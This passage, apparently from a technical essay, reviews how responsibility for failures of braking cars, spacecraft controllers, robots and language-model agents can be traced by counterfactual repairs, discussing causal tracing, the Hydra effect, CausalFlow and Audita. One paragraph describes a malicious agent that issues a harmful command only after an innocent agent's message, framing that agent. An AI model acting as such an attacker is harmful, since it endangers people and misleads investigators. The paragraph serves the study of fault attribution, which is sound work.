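This was tested on three models. In a four-by-four grid, the observed run fell into a dangerous square at the third step. Every permitted alternative ended in the same square until k was raised to 7, which allowed the best alternative to reach the goal. In a simulated epidemic with ten people, the observed policy did nothing. Without a limit, the best alternative vaccinated the one infected person at the start, which ended the outbreak in this model, but the observed run no longer had any bearing on the prediction. Tighter limits still allowed some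 improvement. In a model of sepsis treatment, runs that ended in disaster could be improved only by alternatives far from what had happened, while other poor runs could improve with k at only 3.

People most want to know who was responsible after a disaster. But a reference controller that would have avoided the disaster may have diverged long before it, in which case the best available answer is a general probability. Knowing that a careful controller would have had a 2% chance of a crash on this journey is useful for judging the controller's quality, but it is weaker evidence that a careful controller would have prevented this crash. The method also requires the model's true probabilities, which crash investigators seldom have.

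### Does the norm already assume responsibility?

Using a norm to exclude absurd alternatives requires somebody to decide how the controller should have behaved, and a critic can object that this decision already determines the answer. If the car should have passed the school at 13 mph, it probably made the difference between a collision and none, but if 17 mph was acceptable, the car did better than a person would have. The calculation assumes the standard and can't justify it.

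Comparing the controller with an average driver does not avoid norms, because choosing the average driver over the best one also needs a justification. And if most drivers speed past schools, a car that did the same would bear no responsibility for the outcome under this comparison.

The objection defeats the claim that influence alone is enough, because the account now depends heavily on the norm. A more modest claim survives, since applying the norm requires specifying the controller's task but not assuming that the controller is responsible for any particular crash. An engineer can state the task before anything goes wrong, then calculate whether falling short of it made a difference. The engineer may find that it did not. Braking at 12 m, for example, falls short of the task when the car is travelling at 15 m/s, but it made no difference when the barrier fell 10 m ahead.

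When a controller does worse than the reference, the people who built or released it may have to answer for that, rather than the controller itself. The Restatement compares designs that a manufacturer could have chosen, and the British standard applies to vehicles that a company wants to put on the road. If Porter and colleagues are right that an AI system can have tasks but no duties, the controller has failed at its task, and any breach of duty was by those people.

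## Whether a change that repairs the outcome finds its cause

An investigator who compares a controller with a reasonable alternative can still blame the wrong part of a car. The car with the worn brake pad would have stopped in time with θ at 15 m, since at 12 m/s and with braking of only 5 m/s² it needed 12² / (2 × 5) = 14.4 m. But a braking distance of 12 m was long enough for a car with sound brakes, and an engineer who changed only θ would leave the worn pad in place.

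The crash depended on θ, so in one sense a repair that works identifies a cause. But investigators usually want to find the fault, meaning the part that was not working as it should. A crash also depends on parts that were working properly, so a successful repair may not identify the fault. Investigators can also miss a fault, because correcting it may not prevent the failure if a backup would have produced it anyway.

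### Choosing a layer to change

Researchers had an early chance to compare the two questions in language models, where they could both look for the place a network stores a fact and rewrite the weights there. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase and colleagues used causal tracing, which disrupts a model's processing of a prompt, such as one about a landmark's location, then restores the internal activity of one layer at a time. If restoring a layer brings back the right answer, the layer seems to hold the fact. They then edited the weights of various layers to make the model give a different answer, and found that the tracing results poorly predicted where an edit would work best.

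A successful edit doesn't show that the model stored the old fact in the edited layer. The model's answer depends on many layers in sequence, and a change to one can override what another contributes.

Taheri, Chung and Hadaegh (2025), in *Closing the Loop Inside Neural Networks*, searched for the best layer to change in a controller. Their simulated spacecraft turns by spinning four reaction wheels. A conventional controller handles normal operation, and a six-layer neural network adds corrections when a wheel weakens or something disturbs the craft. After training the network, they chose faults that it had not met in training and added small random numbers to the weights of one layer at a time. They measured the effect on the tracking error, which is the gap between the craft's actual and intended motion:

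effect of layer ℓ = average error with noise in layer ℓ − average error without noise

Layer 4 had the lowest value, so the software adjusted only that layer during operation. In the test, one wheel lost 50% of its effectiveness from 10 to 25 s and another lost 75% from 20 to 50 s. Taheri and colleagues plotted the error when the software adjusted layer 1, layer 4, layer 5 or nothing, and adjusting layer 4 gave the smallest error. They report no figures for the difference. The plot also leaves out the last layer, which several earlier adaptive controllers adjust.

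The fault in this test was in the wheels, and the repair did not change them. A wheel with a quarter of its effectiveness can still deliver the required torque if the controller commands four times as much and the wheel's limits allow it. The tracking error depended on the fourth layer's weights, so the answer to the parameter test is yes, but nothing was wrong with those weights before the wheels weakened.

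The noise score can also miss useful changes. Random increases and decreases partly cancel, so a layer can score close to zero even if the right change to it would help a great deal. Suppose someone applied the score to the braking car at 15 m/s, moving θ from 12 m to 11 m or 13 m with equal probability. The impact speeds would be 7.7 and 5.5 m/s, which average 6.6 m/s, compared with 6.7 m/s at 12 m. The score would be about −0.1 m/s, although raising θ by 3 m would prevent the crash.

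Taheri and colleagues also tried giving the conventional controller an estimate of the damage. Tracking improved for the wheel that had lost 50%, where the estimate was 40%, but got worse for the wheel that had lost 75%, where the estimate was only 45%. Locating the fault is evidently not enough if its size is poorly estimated.

### When another part compensates

Also in 2023, researchers at DeepMind disabled one of a language model's attention layers, which combine information from different words, and found that a later layer compensated for the loss. They called this the Hydra effect. It occurred even in models trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training and might teach a network to cope with missing parts.

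*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) relates this question to the philosophy of causation. Many studies of neural networks use activation patching, in which a researcher records a unit's output, or activation, on one input and substitutes it while the network processes another. For example, the researcher might record a unit's activation on "The managers" and insert it while the model continues "The manager". If the model now ranks "are" above "is", the unit seems to help make verbs agree with their subjects. Mueller argues that changing one unit at a time misses causes when other units can produce the same effect in their place.

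Suppose units A₁ and A₂ both feed a unit B, whose output is the sum of theirs up to a maximum of 10. If each supplies 9, B's output is 10. Removing either one lowers it only to 9, so a researcher who ignores changes below 20% would discard both, although removing both would lower B to 0. Mueller suggests also testing the effect of switching units on. With both units off, switching on A₁ raises B from 0 to 9, which reveals A₁'s contribution.

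The Hydra effect is closer to preemption, because the later layer compensates only when the earlier one fails. Mueller says that removing the first component would reveal its role, and that a researcher would then have to keep it disabled to find the backup. This works if the backup restores only part of the effect. If it restores all of it, removing either component alone changes nothing, just as the collision in the false alarm still happens when the controller's command is stopped.

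Looking only at the final output can also hide the earlier steps that lead to a fault. Mueller re-examined how Pythia 70M, a small language model, continues a numbered list. An earlier study had identified an internal feature that promotes the next number, but not what activated it, because nothing upstream had a large enough effect on the model's prediction. Mueller measured effects on the feature itself and found a chain leading from detectors of particular numbers to detectors of number lists and then of increasing sequences. This method also picked out a detector of citations, which may have reflected the test data more than how the model counts.

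In 2024, it was unclear how often redundancy misleads researchers. Mueller noted that nobody had yet shown that any group of components in a large language model acted at the same time and was truly redundant. Each component usually adds something measurable. He proposed testing the methods on small models built with known redundancy and backups.

Ko (2026), in *From Concepts to Actual Causes*, provides such an example for a robot. The robot is travelling at 1 m/s towards a person 2 m away, and the incident is coming within 0.3 m of them. Its acceleration is

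a = −2h(1 − s) + g

Here h is 1 when the network detects a person, s is a suppressor that blocks braking when it equals 1, and g is a drive that speeds the robot up when it falls below 1 m/s, by 4 times the shortfall. In the incident, h and s are both 1 and g is 0, so the robot detects the person but keeps going, and the fault is the suppressor.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| None | too close after 1.7 s |
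| Suppressor off for the first step only | too close 0.1 s later than before |
| Suppressor off throughout | slows to 0.5 m/s, too close after 3.3 s |
| Suppressor off throughout, drive held at 0 | stops after about 0.25 m |
| Suppressor left on, extra braking of 4 m/s² added | stops after about 0.25 m |

Correcting the suppressor throughout the run doesn't prevent the incident, because the drive pushes harder as the robot slows and exactly cancels the braking at 0.5 m/s. Ko therefore holds the drive at 0, its value in the actual incident, as the modified Halpern–Pearl definition allows. The outcome then depends on the suppressor, so the suppressor counts as a cause, with a degree of responsibility of ½.

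The last row applies Ko's equation to a repair that Ko does not consider. The extra braking outweighs the drive and stops the robot even though the suppressor still blocks the original brakes. So in this example, a repair elsewhere prevents the incident although correcting the fault does not. An engineer who judged each component by whether changing it alone prevented the incident would conclude that the suppressor was not responsible.

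The real policy would try to regain speed after the robot slows down, but Ko's method holds the drive at 0, so the robot never tries. Ko accepts that such verdicts become weaker the more the imagined run differs from the real one. The verdict identifies a component worth correcting, but an engineer who corrects only that component should expect the incident to recur.

Work in 2026 has made the earlier warnings about backups more precise. Ko compares six families of methods for studying networks against four requirements: the change can cover any time step, real observations could produce the substituted activity, the investigator searches for backups in each incident, and the test measures whether the incident itself still happens. None of the six meets all four. But Ko reports no experiment on a real robot model, where the search would cover millions of internal features instead of one drive.

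### Preventing one crash and getting another

A change can also prevent the original failure but cause a different one. Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, studied 32 crashes of a simulated car that a neural network steers around obstacles. They removed obstacles, reran the drive and checked whether the same kind of crash occurred (in their example, a collision with the same obstacle). In one scene, the car still crashed after they removed an obstacle, but in a different way.

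If the investigator records only "crash" or "no crash", that obstacle appears to have made no difference, but if every detail of the path counts, almost any change produces a different outcome. Elimelech and colleagues leave the engineer to decide which crashes count as the same, and anyone applying the parameter test has to make the same decision.

The smallest set of obstacles that reproduced a crash with all the others removed had a median size of 2 in scenes with 6 obstacles, and 3 in scenes with 12 or 15. An exhaustive search of the 15-obstacle scenes took a median of 1,152 simulated drives. Ranking the obstacles by an estimate of their responsibility reduced this to 399, including 200 drives to make the estimate, and still found the smallest sets. In scenes with 6 obstacles, the exhaustive search took fewer drives than the ranking method, at 64.

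These sets are sufficient for the crash but may not be necessary. Removing one of a set's obstacles from the full scene may not prevent the crash if the remaining obstacles would lead to the same crash. The method also excludes from the explanation any obstacle the car had not yet observed, since it could not have influenced the steering.

The car's task was to avoid the obstacles, so the obstacles were not faulty. Removing one can prevent a crash without improving the controller. The sets are more useful for building test scenes that an engineer could use to check whether retraining had helped.

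### Replacing one step at a time

Language-model agents solve problems in steps that an engineer can record, such as a line of reasoning or a search. Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, replace one step of a failed run with a proposed correction and work out what the later steps would then produce. For step sᵢ, the score is

score(sᵢ) = the largest of R₁, R₂, …, R_K

where R_k is 1 if the run succeeds with the k-th proposal in place of sᵢ, and 0 if it fails. They used K = 3, so a step scores 1 if at least one of three proposals rescues the run.

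Suppose an agent has to work out how far a car travels while braking from 15 m/s at 7.5 m/s². The answer is 15 m, but the agent gives 30 m:

1. It notes the speed and the braking strength correctly.
2. It chooses the formula speed² ÷ braking strength, forgetting to double the braking strength.
3. It calculates 225 ÷ 7.5 = 30.
4. It answers 30 m.

The table shows three possible proposals for each step before the answer, with the distance that results from each.

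| Step | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 | Proposal 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | same figures, reworded: 30 | speed as 54 km/h: 388.8 | braking rounded to 8: 28.1 | 0 |
| 2 | speed ÷ braking: 2 | speed² ÷ (2 × braking): 15 | speed × braking: 112.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 225 ÷ 7.5: 30 | 225 ÷ (2 × 7.5): 15 | 15 ÷ 7.5: 2 | 1 |

Only the second step contains a mistake. The third step applied the wrong formula correctly, yet it also scores 1 because a later step can undo an earlier error. Even the first step could score 1 if a proposal misread the braking strength as 15 m/s². The wrong formula would then give 225 ÷ 15 = 15, so the two errors would produce the right answer. Since the score takes the best result, trying more proposals can raise it but never lower it.

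Bonagiri and colleagues applied the method to four sets of problems and repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%). They compared it with Self-Refine and Self-Reflection, two methods in which a model criticises and rewrites its own work.

| Task | Failed runs | Repaired by CausalFlow | Best rival method's repair rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 330 | 173 (52.4%) | 21.3% |
| Programming | 488 | 201 (41.2%) | 80.3% |
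| Difficult web questions | 146 | 32 (21.9%) | 17.3% |
| Medical browsing | 335 | 149 (44.5%) | 6.7% |

Each method had its own set of failures, so the rates are not directly comparable. In mathematics, CausalFlow needs the agent to record its steps in a fixed format, which lowered the agent's initial accuracy from 88.1% to 75.0%. The repairs brought accuracy back to 88.1%, the same as an agent that answered directly. Bonagiri and colleagues also report 523 passes and 488 failures among 947 programming problems, but those counts total 1,011.

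The programming results are the most informative about whether a repair locates the cause. Self-Refine repaired about twice the share of failures that CausalFlow did. It rewrote programs broadly instead of testing individual steps, so its high repair rate is no evidence that it can locate an error. CausalFlow's smaller repairs are easier to inspect, but the stopping-distance example shows that a small repair can still be in the wrong place.

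A "successful" run may also be only a predicted success. Bonagiri and colleagues describe running code to test only the programming repairs and using a language model to predict the result for the other tasks, although an appendix says the mathematics repairs were executed too. When they checked 30 browsing repairs of each type by hand and set aside the unclear ones, the model's predictions were right for 90.9% of the web questions and 86.2% of the medical ones.

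The prompt that generated the corrections included the right answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. Without the answer, the share of proposed corrections that succeeded fell from 63% to 41% on 21 failed web runs and from 65% to 59% on 61 medical runs. It barely changed for mathematics and rose for programming. Some repairs on the web questions may therefore have worked because the model had the answer. A correction written with the answer available can supply the missing fact at almost any step.

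Bonagiri and colleagues also report that between 68% and 84% of the steps flagged by the score were truly responsible, depending on the task. But they count a step as truly responsible if some replacement rescues the run, and the score flags steps by the same test. The figure should therefore always be 100% by their formulas, so the lower figures presumably reflect a separate round of checking. Either way, the figures measure whether repairs succeed and are not independent evidence of where the errors were.

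### Several causes and broken duties

Testing one step at a time has the weakness Mueller described inside networks. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, examined this weakness in groups of agents and robots that send one another commands. Their software, Audita, first discards commands whose effects never reached the outcome. It applies the modified Halpern–Pearl definition to the rest and gives each cause a degree of responsibility. It then reruns the incident to check that removing the cause reduces the risk of harm.

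Du and Chen built simulated factory incidents based on public records of robot accidents, with the responsible parties known in advance. The table gives the average error in the responsibility each method assigned, where 0 is a perfect match. The middle column is for Audita without its register of duties, which lists what each agent was supposed to do.

| Incident | One change at a time | Audita, causes only | Audita with duties |
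|---|---|---|---|
| Two commands, each sufficient | 1.000 | 0.667 | 0 |
| Real cause and an identical command with no effect | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0 |
| Preempted command | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Missing command to halt | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Chain of commands | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Testing one change at a time fails, as expected, when two commands are each sufficient for the harm. It makes no errors on the preemption incidents, so removing the actual cause presumably prevents the harm in those incidents, unlike in the false alarm.

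Most of Audita's advantage comes from the duties. The more careful definition of causation improves only the top row, and the error there is still 0.667. Du and Chen found the same in a second experiment, in which a planner, three solvers, an aggregator and a verifier worked on school mathematics. Testing one change at a time and Audita without duties both had an error of 0.408, and adding the duties to Audita reduced its error to 0.170. Du and Chen score against a standard that holds an agent responsible only if it broke a duty, and a purely causal method has no information about duties. The results support their combined method for assigning responsibility, but they are weak evidence that its causal part finds causes better than simpler tests do.

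In the mathematics experiment, a repair could often succeed without correcting the original error. In 138 of 145 failures, a solver made a mistake and the aggregator also failed in its duty to combine the solvers' answers correctly. Correcting the aggregator would have prevented these failures even if the solver's mistake had remained. An investigator who had to blame only the solver or only the aggregator would have missed the other's failure.

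A malicious agent can deliberately make an innocent agent a but-for cause of harm. Du and Chen describe an attacker that issues a harmful command only if an innocent agent has sent a particular message. Removing the message prevents the harm, so the innocent agent counts as a but-for cause. In 600 simulated attacks of this and a related type, the innocent agent's degree of causal responsibility rose to 1 every time, but Audita never classified it as culpable because it had broken no duty. Blocking the message would repair the outcome, but the attacker could still wait for a different message.

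When only one change was allowed, a repair guided by Audita's verdicts prevented 2.4 times as much simulated harm as a randomly chosen one. Random choice is a low standard, and a comparison with repairs guided by single changes would better show the value of Audita's extra steps. Audita's advantage depends on being able to rerun the incident. When Du and Chen applied a reduced version to 184 recorded failures that could not be rerun, it named the right agent in 40.8% of them, no better than language models judging the same records (41% to 51%).

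### Evidence about parameters

These experiments changed different things, and only some of them changed what the parameter test asks about.

| Study | What the researchers changed | Direct evidence about parameters? |
|---|---|---|
| Hase and colleagues | activations to locate a fact, weights to edit it | yes, from the edits |
| Hydra effect | activations | no |
| Taheri and colleagues | weights of one layer | yes |
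| Ko | activations in a toy model | only in a special case |
| Elimelech and colleagues | obstacles, and so the network's inputs | no |
| Bonagiri and colleagues | steps of reasoning and tool use | no |
| Du and Chen | messages between agents | no |

Replacing an activation or a step is like making the braking car brake at 15 m on one approach without changing θ. The replacement doesn't show which parameters would have made the controller act differently. Ko's suppressor is a special case because it is always on. If a single parameter kept it on, holding it off throughout the run would have the same effect as changing that parameter. In a real network, an activation usually varies with the input, and no single weight sets it.

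The two studies that changed weights both provide evidence against inferring the cause of an outcome from a change that repairs it. However, neither examined a crash caused by faulty parameters, the most important case for a learned controller.

### Testing a repair on new failures

An engineer can tell a fault from a convenient place to intervene by testing the repair on failures that were not used to choose it. For the car with the worn pad, the two candidate repairs are a new pad, which restores braking at 7.5 m/s², and a θ of 15 m. The table gives the impact speed in m/s at three approach speeds.

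| Repair | At 12 m/s | At 13 m/s | At 15 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 7.0 | 10.2 |
| New pad | stops | stops | 6.7 |
| θ of 15 m | stops | 4.4 | 8.7 |
| Both | stops | stops | stops |

Both repairs prevent the original crash at 12 m/s, but only the new pad prevents the one at 13 m/s. This favours the pad as the explanation. At 15 m/s neither repair is enough alone, so an engineer who tried them separately might wrongly conclude that neither part was at fault.

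The new crash at 13 m/s is useful because the two explanations predict different results for it. With a θ of 17 m, the car would have stopped at 13 m/s too, since it needed only 16.9 m, and the test would not have distinguished the explanations. An engineer who chose θ after seeing the new crashes could easily find such a value. The engineer should therefore choose each repair, and predict which crashes it will prevent, before running the test.

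Success on new failures shows that a repair works generally, but not where the fault was. A rule limiting the car to 10 m/s would prevent every crash in the table, because even with the worn pad the car would need only 10 m to stop. Better evidence comes from putting the suspected fault back. If fitting a worn pad to a sound car makes it crash at 12 and 13 m/s, and fitting a new one stops the crashes, the pad explains which cars crash. For the same reason, Mueller advises switching a component on as well as off. He also recommends test data that differ in controlled ways from the data used to find the component.

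An engineer could train a neural network controller with a known fault and check whether a method finds that fault. Ko proposes planting such faults, along with backups, but warns that they must resemble natural ones. Du and Chen ran a similar test with missing commands. After finalizing their method, Audita, they tested it on 74 incidents of a new type, in which a robot struck a worker during maintenance because nobody had issued the command to halt. Audita identified the missing command as the cause every time, while testing one change at a time always identified the robot that moved. This supports their claim that the method extends to new incidents, but they had built the incidents and supplied the list of duties themselves.

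CausalFlow could be tested more strictly. Bonagiri and colleagues suggest training agents on the pairs of wrong and corrected steps. Someone could train one agent on the pairs from half of the failures, train a second on equally good corrections to steps that the score did not flag, and test both on the remaining failures. If the first agent avoided more of these failures than the second, and did no worse on problems it could solve before the training, the score would have identified something about the errors that other corrections do not capture.

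Even then, the result would be about failures in general. Suppose new pads prevent 90 of 100 new collisions. The collision under investigation might be like the other ten, perhaps because that car was travelling at 15 m/s. To find out whether this collision depended on the pad, an engineer still has to rerun that approach with a new pad and check whether anything else would have caused the crash anyway.
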